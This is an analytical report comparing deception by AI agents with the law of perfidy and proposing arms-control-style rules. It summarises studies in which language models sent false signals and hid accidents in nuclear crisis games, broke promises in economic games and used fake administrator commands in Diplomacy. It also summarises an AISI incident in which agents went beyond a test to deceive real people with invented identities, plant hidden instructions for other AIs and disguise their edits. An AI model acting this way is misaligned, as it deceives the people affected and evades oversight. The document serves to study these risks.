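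Both authors admit that combining the two methods is technically difficult, because a network allows an enormous number of possible situations and actions. The penalty also works only if the training process detects the misuse. A list of forbidden names would not catch an agent that imitates the timing and volume of a relief agency's traffic. Operators could add a fixed filter that blocks some actions regardless of the score, but it would depend on the same list.

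They propose that protected organisations use a digital emblem that others can authenticate, and point to the ICRC's Authenticated Digital Emblem, which was tested at an exercise run by CCDCOE. An agent is very unlikely to forge a sign that depends on a cryptographic certificate. But attackers who also spare systems that merely look humanitarian would still be easy to fool. Civilians have no emblem, so any agent could still pose as a civilian, which Kwik and Wiese consider probably lawful.

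## How do AI agents deceive in tests, simulations and real systems?

An AI agent is a system that chooses its own series of actions to pursue a goal. Kwik and Wiese's cyber defence agent, which learns to pose as the ICRC, is hypothetical. But researchers have seen other AI agents deceive opponents in simulated crises and economic games, and in July 2026 some agents tried to deceive real people on the internet. Most of these agents ran on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

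Most of the deceptions resemble ruses, because the agents hid or misstated their plans. A few come closer to perfidy, because an agent made a false claim that should have led the other side to lower its guard. No study reports an agent faking a status that IHL protects, though most gave the agents no chance to. "Ruse" and "perfidy" are only comparisons here, because none of the deceptions happened in an armed conflict.

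### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of language models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the Cold War powers, one with better technology and more warheads and the other with a larger army. The seven scenarios included a race for rare minerals, a test of an alliance and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won.

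On every turn, each model assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal stating its intended move and a private action that did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000, but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The side that chose the more aggressive option gained territory, so the rules rewarded escalation. To simulate accidents, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing a model's nuclear option with a more drastic one, and only that model would know it was an accident.

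Payne counted a signal as matching the action if their scores were within 50 points of each other. The first three rows of the table give shares of turns. The next three give shares of the 14 games each model played, counting both sides of its game against itself. The last row excludes the games models played against themselves.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
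| Action was more aggressive | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action was less aggressive | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Games won against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The 50-point margin is generous for conventional war, where the options have similar scores. A model that announced border incursions (50 points) and then struck deep inside enemy territory (90 points) would count as having kept its word. The match rates therefore probably understate how often the models misstated their conventional plans.

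Claude's signals were mostly accurate at low levels of force, matching its action 84 per cent of the time when that action scored below 200. It went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time when its action scored between 200 and 500, and 60 per cent of the time above 500. In one game against GPT-5.2, for example, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, then threatened the enemy's major cities. Payne thinks Claude was building trust at low stakes to exploit it later. He may be right, but the figures exaggerate the pattern because they group turns by the action Claude took, and turns in which it exceeded its signal tend to fall into the higher-scoring groups.

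GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in them. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Both all-out wars recorded for it resulted from the accident rule, after it had chosen a lesser nuclear option. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting a reputation for bluffing in one of those games, against Gemini. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini predicted another conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. But GPT-5.2 had signalled exactly those strikes that turn. Gemini was wrong because it had learned to ignore GPT-5.2's threats. The only false signals were the earlier ones, when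 GPT-5.2 threatened more than it did.

Opponents rated Claude's signals "highly credible" 51 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2's 52 per cent, but Gemini's only 21 per cent. They failed to adjust to Claude's habit of exceeding its signals, although they could see a record of its recent signals and actions. Opponents seldom backed down under pressure, de-escalating after 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included threats and demonstrations. The rate was lower after actual nuclear use, though Payne gives it as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in another. Explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" led to de-escalation in 77 of 285 cases.

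Those figures measure responses to force and threats. Payne does not report how often an opponent held back because it believed a false signal, and the design may have made that impossible. In one part of his appendix, he says each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, after both had acted, but in another he describes the signals as a way to communicate within a turn. If the first description is correct, a false signal could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead the opponent about the move that went with it, whereas perfidy requires the victim to trust the deceiver before the attack.

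Payne reports no faked truce or surrender. The ladder included eight kinds of concession, among them a ceasefire proposal and complete surrender, and no model chose any of them as its action. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, in about 7 per cent of choices. However, a model could fake a truce only by signalling a ceasefire and then attacking, and Payne does not break down the signals by type, so his results do not rule this out. He writes that the models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing aggressive actions, which could describe a feigned stand-down. But the cases he details show models overstating or understating how far they would escalate. In a real war, that would be misinformation, which Article 37 allows.

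The models also concealed accidental escalations, which happened in 18 of the 21 games. The game prompted them to consider telling their opponents that an escalation was unintended, but none did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. This silence is closer to a ruse than to perfidy because it makes no false claim about legal protection, but it may have been among the most dangerous deceptions in the experiment.

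Payne describes the models' deception as spontaneous. Nobody told them to lie, but the game had them choose a signal and an action separately, and the instructions described one leader as "unpredictable" and "cunning", with a style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that last phrase when it described its own unpredictability as a tool. The scenarios also put heavy pressure on the players, who were told in one that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how often any of them would deceive an opponent without such a script. He also accepts that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident about every finding. The developers have all released newer models since.

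Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models show how the models behave, not how people behave in a crisis. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because the published literature on nuclear strategy has much more on threats and resolve than on accepting defeat or ending a limited nuclear war. Their first point matters less here, because this section is about how AI agents behave. Their second suggests that the behaviour could change if developers trained the models on different texts.

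### Broken promises

Economic games make it easier to tell when an agent has broken its word, because researchers know exactly what each choice is worth. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 of enjoyment and costs $2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gains $3. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16 and each person's share to $3.20, so he gains $6.80 and the others only $1.80. If everyone switches, each gains just $2. Each diner therefore gains most by promising to order cheaply, persuading the others to do so and then ordering the expensive dish.

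Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models on this game and five others. They gave each model the rules, a choice it had supposedly announced in public, and the choices the other players had announced. The model then chose in private. On average, the models broke the announced promise in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2 per cent, and the smaller of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba had the lowest, at 29.4 per cent. The other seven ranged from 54 to 67 per cent.

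The models broke their promises 73 per cent of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

These rates are high, but the experiment does not quite test betrayal. The researchers assigned the announcements, so no model chose the promise it broke. The instructions told each model to maximise its own payout, and the other players were only described in the prompt, so nobody was deceived. At most, the models resemble a soldier who surrenders sincerely and later grabs a rifle, which is not perfidy.

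Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises for signs that the models recognised they were breaking them. For most of the models, the reasoning usually showed little or no such awareness. The researchers note that a model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) comes closer to measuring intent. In its repeated games, the agents wrote private plans before they acted, so the researchers could check whether an agent had already planned to break its commitment. Agents that broke a commitment had usually planned to, and in the games where they did so most often, the private plan described the deception more than 90 per cent of the time. Each of the three models kept nearly all its commitments in some games and broke nearly all of them in others.

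The study's results for the Diner's Dilemma show why a rate of broken promises can mislead. A GPT model broke its commitments in 96.7 per cent of trials and a Llama model, made by Meta, in 98.4 per cent, but only the GPT agents' lies led to a worse result for the group. The GPT agents all ended up with $2 each, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish. The Llama agents lied the other way round, announcing the expensive dish but nearly always ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of $2.99 each, almost as much as if everyone had cooperated.

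In both studies the agent deceives by making a false statement about what it will do next, which makes the deception ruse-like. Grotius might have judged it more harshly, since he thought a promise gave even an enemy a right to rely on it. Article 37 would be relevant only if the promise concerned protection under IHL, such as a promise to spare soldiers who lay down their arms. Promises about dinner, or about how many fish to take from a shared lake (another game used by Shi and colleagues), don't concern such protection.

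Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe, allows a richer kind of deceit. Seven players negotiate alliances in private and then write their orders in secret, so a player can promise to help a neighbour and then attack him. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training, and reports that the models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other.

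In one experiment, the researchers set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve its relations in a single round of negotiation, and prescribed the method to use. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. They also let Turkey send messages that posed as compulsory commands from an administrator. These messages won over other powers about as often as the most successful ordinary method, but moved their attitudes more than twice as far.

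That fake command is closest to imitating an enemy commander on the radio, which is a ruse. It invites comparison with perfidy because it was designed to make a machine comply automatically, but it claimed authority rather than protection. The experiment shows only that deception can work, since the researchers told Turkey which method to use. Every recipient was a copy of the same small model, Mistral-Small, and the researchers did not test whether stronger models are as easy to fool.

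A little evidence suggests that negotiation can also restrain an agent. OpenAI's o3 clearly outperformed Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when the rules did not allow players to talk. When they could negotiate, its lead was too small to be statistically significant. This fits Duffy and colleagues' earlier suspicion that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, but does not prove it.

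### Does any benchmark test for perfidy?

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, proposes one for military decisions that draws explicitly on IHL. He ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for the states involved. His four metrics measure how often a model targets civilian objects, how often it targets objects with both civilian and military uses, and the average and maximum civilian harm it accepts.

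All three models attacked civilian objects in some simulations. The best model committed this breach in 16.7 per cent of simulations and the worst in 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average harm the models accepted also rose as the crises went on.

The four metrics record whether a model respects other people's protected status, but not whether it would commit perfidy by faking that status itself. An agent that never fires on an ambulance might still paint a red cross on its own trucks to help them get through. The other experiments do not test this either. Payne's ladder includes a ceasefire and a surrender, but no medical units, civilians or wounded soldiers for a model to impersonate. The games used by Shi and colleagues have no protected status at all, and neither does Diplomacy.

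A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could give an agent a convoy to move past an enemy who holds fire whenever he receives a medical code, and let it choose which code to transmit. They could then repeat the test with an enemy who ignores the codes. If the agent chose the medical code much more often in the first version, it would be exploiting the enemy's restraint. The researchers could also vary the instructions to see whether a reminder of the law would stop it. If the convoy then attacked the enemy who had let it pass, the agent's conduct would match the outward form of perfidy.

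### False identities on the live internet

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a routine test of how well seven models could solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

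In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

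Agents also sent harmful files and misleading messages to real people, and planted hidden instructions where they reasoned other AI systems might find and follow them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. AISI found no evidence that any of this caused real-world harm.

The hidden instructions and edited posts are concealment, so they resemble ruses. The false identities come closer to perfidy than anything in the games. The agent posed as several ordinary people with no stake in the attack to get the maintainer to relax his guard, much as a fighter in farm clothes poses as a harmless villager. Enough fake contributors could also make maintainers suspicious of genuine newcomers, just as false surrenders endanger sincere ones.

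But the deception falls well short of the legal definition of perfidy, because the invented people claimed no protection under IHL and the maintainer had no duty to trust them. Kwik and Wiese's scenario would be closer to perfidy.

The incident does provide real evidence for one step in that scenario, in which a system discovers a deception because it serves its goal. AISI writes that nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of pursuing its task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

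AISI's choices made the behaviour more likely. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so these were not the versions available to the public. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but some agents acted the same way when they had all they needed to solve it as intended.

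The numbers are also hard to generalise. Without the single GPT-5.6 Sol run, the other nine are about one in five of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. But most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Some later agents also built on what earlier ones left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is also uncertain how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people. If it took the maintainer for a character in the exercise, its invention of colleagues is weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it recognised as real. AISI's evidence on this point is mixed, and its analysis was unfinished when it published the report. AISI also said that it planned an independent review by METR, a research organisation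 that evaluates AI models, though the two had not yet settled what the review would cover.

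## Would a rule like the perfidy ban prevent escalation?

A rule modelled on the perfidy ban would prevent some escalation, but it would not cover several of the deceptions most likely to start a war. Some deceptions are dangerous because they undermine trust in signals that opponents rely on when deciding to hold back, such as a white flag or a hotline message. Others convince an opponent that an attack is coming, so it strikes first.

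The perfidy ban protects some signals of restraint, and only in armed conflict. It does not address false alarms, and Article 37 lists mock operations among lawful ruses. States have dealt with false alarms in other agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and not to hide certain weapons from each other's satellites. Those promises are a better model than Article 37 for some of what AI agents might do.

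### How a false alarm can start a war

Suppose a leader sees signs that a rival may be about to attack. If he strikes first, he starts a war and loses 30. If he waits and the rival attacks, he loses 100. If he waits and nothing happens, he loses nothing. Striking first is better if he thinks the chance of an attack is above 30/100, or 30 per cent.

On a quiet day, a leader might put the chance that a rival is about to attack at 5 per cent. Then the rival simulates a missile launch, and his estimate jumps to 70 per cent. The rival's officers call him on a hotline and explain that it is only an exercise. Whether the call calms him depends on how often a real attacker would say the same thing.

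Let *q* be his estimate before the call, and *f* the share of real attackers who would falsely claim to be holding an exercise. If everyone who really is holding an exercise says so, the chance of an attack after the call is

*qf* / (*qf* + 1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1, this is 0.07/0.37, or about 19 per cent, and he waits. With *f* = 0.2 it is 0.14/0.44, or about 32 per cent, and he strikes. A rule against lying on the hotline would help by keeping *f* low. A rule against simulated launches would help more, because his estimate would have stayed at 5 per cent and he would not have needed the call.

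The numbers are invented, and leaders do not decide by formula. The example fits better when whoever strikes first can destroy much of the other side's force, as with aircraft parked in the open, than when a rival has nuclear missiles that would survive a first strike. Against such missiles, attacking may be as bad for the attacker as waiting, and then no false alarm makes it worthwhile. The example also fits an AI system with a fixed threshold for recommending an attack better than it fits a nervous president, who may decide to wait.

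### Sorting six deceptions

The table sorts six deceptions by whether they damage a signal of restraint and whether they make an attack look imminent.

| | An attack does not look imminent | An attack looks imminent |
|---|---|---|
| Damages a signal of restraint | Feigned surrender; false stand-down message | Forged hotline message |
| Leaves signals of restraint intact | Camouflage; inflated claim of strength | Simulated missile launch |

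Of the six, only the feigned surrender is a clear case for the perfidy ban.

In a false stand-down, one side announces that its forces are returning to base while it prepares to attack. During a war, this might be perfidy if the announcement amounts to a ceasefire. If the side announces only that its bombers have landed, that is misinformation about plans, which is a ruse. Before a war, a false stand-down cannot be perfidy. In each case the victim will distrust the next stand-down, even if it is sincere.

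How to classify a forged hotline message depends on its content. A message in a rival's name announcing a missile launch would cause immediate alarm and, once both sides discovered the forgery, make them doubt later messages, so it does both kinds of damage. A forged message saying that all is well is in the same category as the false stand-down. The forger might also be a third party who wants the two states to fight, and Article 37 concerns only deceptions between adversaries.

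A simulated missile launch can be dangerous even if nobody means to deceive. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officials feared it was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. A rule that banned only intentional betrayals of trust would not have addressed this danger.

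Camouflage and boasting are in the safest category, but they are not always harmless. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba while assuring the United States that it was sending only defensive weapons, and the discovery caused the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. A few years earlier, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had exaggerated how many long-range missiles the country had, which helped persuade the United States to build more of its own. Such boasts feed an arms race over years, much more slowly than a simulated launch, which can cause panic in minutes.

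### How far the comparison with perfidy goes

The main strength of the comparison is that states have their own reasons to obey the perfidy ban. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who study military technology, think the ideal rules are those that a state would harm its own interests by breaking. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, they give the perfidy ban as an example, because an army that fakes surrenders encourages its enemy to refuse real ones.

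A government that fakes a stand-down similarly loses a way to calm the next crisis. It may have a stronger reason than a soldier to keep the rule. When a soldier fakes surrender to stage an ambush, most of the harm falls on people who try to surrender afterwards, but a government that has lied on a hotline may need the same hotline a month later. This reasoning fails if the government expects its lie to win the war outright, because it would then have no next crisis to calm.

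Article 37 would also need major changes to work in a crisis. It would have to apply before fighting starts. It would have to cover deception even when nobody is killed, injured or captured, because the harm from a false stand-down may be that nobody trusts the hotline enough to use it again. And it would have to work without proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent came up with the deception itself. With these changes, the rule would look more like an agreement the American and Soviet navies have already tried than like Article 37.

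### The ban on simulated attacks

During the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) lists low passes by aircraft, deliberate bumping and mock attacks. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making another close pass by the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

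Article III of the agreement forbids ships to simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Article IV forbids aircraft to simulate attacks on ships or other aircraft, or to perform aerobatics over ships. A protocol signed in 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

The instructions to American commanders in the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) define forbidden simulated attacks as "aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes or other weapons" at Russian ships and aircraft. The definition does not depend on what the gunner intended, what the other captain believed or whether anyone was harmed. A captain who thinks a Russian ship has broken the rule must supply video or a series of photographs showing how the weapon and his own ship were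 moving.

According to Pedrozo, incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. In 1973 the two countries sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and no serious incident occurred between them. Pedrozo gives the agreement part of the credit. But relations between the two governments were also improving in the early 1970s, and the figures cover all incidents, so they do not show what the ban on simulated attacks achieved by itself.

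Evidence from years when relations were worse is more useful, because good relations cannot explain it. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes a dispute from 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the Incidents at Sea Agreement six times in eight days near the USS Harlan County, an American ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans considered postponing the annual review meeting. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the meeting was the place to complain about violations, and the American delegation went to Moscow as planned.

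Three years later, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Americans also changed some of their habits after the Soviets complained about how American aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's arrangement, but his government rarely praised Soviet compliance.

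The agreement did not stop every dangerous encounter. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea. The Soviet Union claimed those waters as its territorial sea, where the agreement does not apply. It also covers submarines only while they are on the surface.

A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities used the 1972 text as its model and extended the approach to land and territorial waters. Among other things, it forbids hazardous interference with the other side's command and control networks. Jamming a network clearly falls within that ban, but it is less clear whether forging a message on it does, because the network keeps working normally.

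Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China, partly because Chinese law enforcement ships and fishing boats did most of the harassing, and a deal between navies would not bind them. In March 2009, for instance, two Chinese cargo ships stopped directly in front of the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Horowitz and Scharre add that incidents between American and Chinese forces continued after the two countries reached maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014. A rule for AI agents that bound only armed forces could have the same weakness, since a state could leave the forging of messages to contractors or criminal gangs.

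The Incidents at Sea Agreement turned fifty in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Winkler thought the war might justify withdrawing from such agreements, but also that the negotiators had designed this one for exactly that kind of period. Russia has similar agreements with several NATO members, including Greece, Portugal and Turkey, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

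### The ban on hiding missiles

The day after they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two better-known arms control agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, so each side checked the other's compliance by "national technical means", mainly satellites, radars and listening posts.

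Both agreements barred interference with these means and "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", though neither country had to change its existing construction practices. The clause still allowed other camouflage. An army could hide its tanks in a forest, but not the launchers that the other side was entitled to count.

The compliance record is mixed. In 1974 American officials noticed that the Soviet Union was concealing more of its missile programmes. They raised this in a joint commission that dealt with complaints, and by early 1975 they judged that the concealment was no longer growing. The Soviets complained about shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction, and the Americans later made the shelters smaller. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting missile test data to make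 verification harder, and the two sides did not settle that dispute for years.

Neither agreement is still in force. The Interim Agreement was a "holding action" meant to last five years (Aerospace Corporation, 2021), and the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It again banned concealment that impeded verification, and added inspections and data exchanges.

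Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, along with its ban on concealment. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that verification had already been largely dormant for three years, although both sides said they were still keeping to the limits.

No successor to New START is close. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that President Trump had turned down Russia's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and that the United States is not negotiating with Russia or China.

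The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds for expecting talks soon, according to *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), a report by the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE. He also wanted any framework to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. This could bring AI into the talks, but would make them longer and harder.

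*From declaration to feasibility*, the European Council on Foreign Relations' analysis of the Shenzhen declaration, notes that the United States and Russia still carry out several measures from the Cold War. They have agreed to warn each other before certain missile launches, as have China and Russia. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it voluntarily gave notice of its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

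Unlike a simulated attack, a launch notice keeps a real launch from looking like the start of a war. A false notice that disguised a real attack would be one of the most harmful deceptions possible, because it would give states reason to fear every announced test.

### What a list for AI agents could contain

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" based partly on the 1972 agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous military systems behave when they meet, especially in the air and at sea. States could also share information about where they deploy such systems and use a hotline when something goes wrong. The agreement would have to be written down, though it could be legally non-binding.

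They think this could work even though nobody can see another country's software. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how a drone's code will respond to a warning shot. A rule about conduct only requires other countries to see what the drone actually does. Later expert discussions led by Scharre and Thomas Shugart also considered rule sets for autonomous and uncrewed systems, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*.

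A list of forbidden deceptions, which Horowitz and Scharre do not provide, should cover lies that make restraint harder, and it can draw on known problems between AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues name conflict as one of three ways groups of advanced agents can fail. The causes they discuss include private information and an inability to make credible commitments. An agent that cannot make its promises believable may end up in a fight that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

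The table gives five possible entries.

| Forbidden deception | What it damages | What an agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| False offer to talk | Opponents stop answering sincere offers | Refuse to talk, or break off talks |
| False stand-down | Real withdrawals look like traps | Hide where its forces are |
| Feigned malfunction | Real faults look like attacks | Conceal a real fault |
| Impersonating a human or a neutral system | The opponent misjudges who made a decision, or attacks an outsider | Not say whether a person is in control |
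| Forged emergency traffic | Rescuers and commanders ignore real warnings, or act on false ones | Send false reports about its own plans by ordinary channels |

Suppose an uncrewed boat feigns a malfunction, broadcasting that its steering has failed as it drifts towards an enemy harbour. The guards let it come close because they do not want to start a war over a broken boat, and it then fires on them. A month later, another boat really loses its steering, and the guards sink it at long range. Its owner, who knows that the fault was genuine, sees an unprovoked attack. The entry on feigned malfunctions should not cover a damaged drone that lies still to avoid notice, for the same reason that the perfidy ban allows a frightened soldier to play dead.

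Impersonating a human matters because opponents respond differently to a decision than to a software error. A commander may overlook a drone that strays across a border, but not one that an officer sent. Horowitz and Scharre hope their agreement would reduce doubt about how far people intended what an autonomous system did. An agent that signs its messages with the name of an officer who has never read them adds to that doubt. In the AISI tests of July 2026, an agent invented human identities to influence an open-source maintainer.

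Posing as a neutral system could also bring an outside country into the war. Article 39's ban on using neutral flags and uniforms does not mention a neutral system's digital identity.

Of the five entries on the list, only forged emergency traffic, such as a fake launch warning, can make an attack look imminent. Most simulated attacks involve no message, so the list would need a sixth entry, copied from the 1972 agreement. It would say that an agent should not aim weapons at another state's forces, or send a swarm towards them in an attack formation, merely to see how they react. This rule would matter more for machines than for sailors. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could announce that their autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If both sides adopted that policy, neither would start a fight, provided their ships could tell a mock attack from a real one.

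The list would also have to define its entries by conduct, since a term like "false stand-down" seems to require proof of what someone was thinking. A treaty could instead presume a stand-down was false if the same side attacked within, say, 24 hours and could not point to a new provocation. The state that ran the agent would then have to explain itself, whether or not anyone had planned the deception. This presumption would sometimes blame a government that had changed its mind, which is tolerable if the consequence is a complaint at an annual meeting, but not if it is a prison sentence.

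A ban on lying has no effect on an agent that stays silent, as the models in Payne's simulated crises did about their accidental escalations. One remedy, modelled on launch notices, could be a duty to report an accident as soon as it happens. A wider duty to report faults would probably fail, because a ship that admits its weapons are not working invites attack. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar failure in the First World War, when older rules on capturing merchant ships required submarines to surface. Surfacing exposed them to attack, and the incentive to break the rules led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

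### Objections to the list

The list would leave boasts, empty threats and dummy missiles lawful, because nobody relies on a rival's boasts when deciding to hold back. This matters because bluffing can prevent wars. A weak state that convinces its neighbour it has twice as many missiles as it really has may never have to use them. This is a good argument against requiring AI agents to be honest in general, since that might remove a useful deterrent.

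The objection is stronger against the ban on simulated attacks, because such attacks can also show resolve. The American and Soviet navies gave up that signal in 1972, but they could still show resolve by sending a carrier group to a troubled coast, without making the other side's captains guess whether a missile was coming.

Some lies also calm a crisis. In December 1937 Japanese aircraft sank an American gunboat, the USS Panay, on the Yangtze River. Japan apologised, called the attack a mistake and paid compensation. Many Americans suspected it had been deliberate, but the United States accepted the explanation and the crisis passed. A ban on feigned accidents might have removed a way out that both governments wanted.

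That is the hardest case for the list, because a false claim of technical failure can help once, but if one follows every deliberate attack, nobody will believe the claim when it is true. The best answer is probably to limit who may tell this lie. A foreign minister who calls an attack a mistake knows the risk and will have to deal with the same government next year. An agent that learned that such excuses reduce retaliation might use one after every attack. The list could therefore forbid agents to claim a malfunction that did not happen, without adding any restriction on governments.

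Other calming lies fall outside the list. To end the Cuban missile crisis, the United States privately promised to remove its missiles from Turkey and publicly denied making a deal. Both governments knew the truth, so the denial did not reduce their trust in each other. It misled the American public and US allies, which may be objectionable for other reasons.

A rival could also use a published list to choose which signals to forge. If a country's systems hold back whenever they receive a distress call or an offer to talk, the rival can make them hold back by faking one. The compliance paradox applies here too, since the side that follows the list most faithfully is the easiest to exploit. In the earlier example, attackers would only have to fake the hotline message in one case out of five, instead of one in ten, to make the leader strike.

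A list of banned deceptions would tell a rival little that it could not learn from existing treaties, because the signals it protects are already public and have to be. A white flag works because everybody knows what it means, and a distress frequency known to only one navy would not save anyone else's sailors. The list could name types of deception without publishing the technical details of any system. It would also make violations easier to condemn. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, points out that lying is easier when there are no agreed rules that other states can use to name and shame the liar.

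The objection is strongest against a system that accepts any message in the right format, because a program can send ten thousand false distress calls in a minute. Publishing the list without making the signals hard to forge could then leave the states that follow it worse off than before.

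## How could an AI agent check that a protective signal is genuine?

An AI agent can check a protective signal that carries a digital signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The ICRC is developing a digital counterpart of the red cross that works this way. A signature shows who made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. This method also can't verify the surrender of a soldier who can signal it only by raising his hands.

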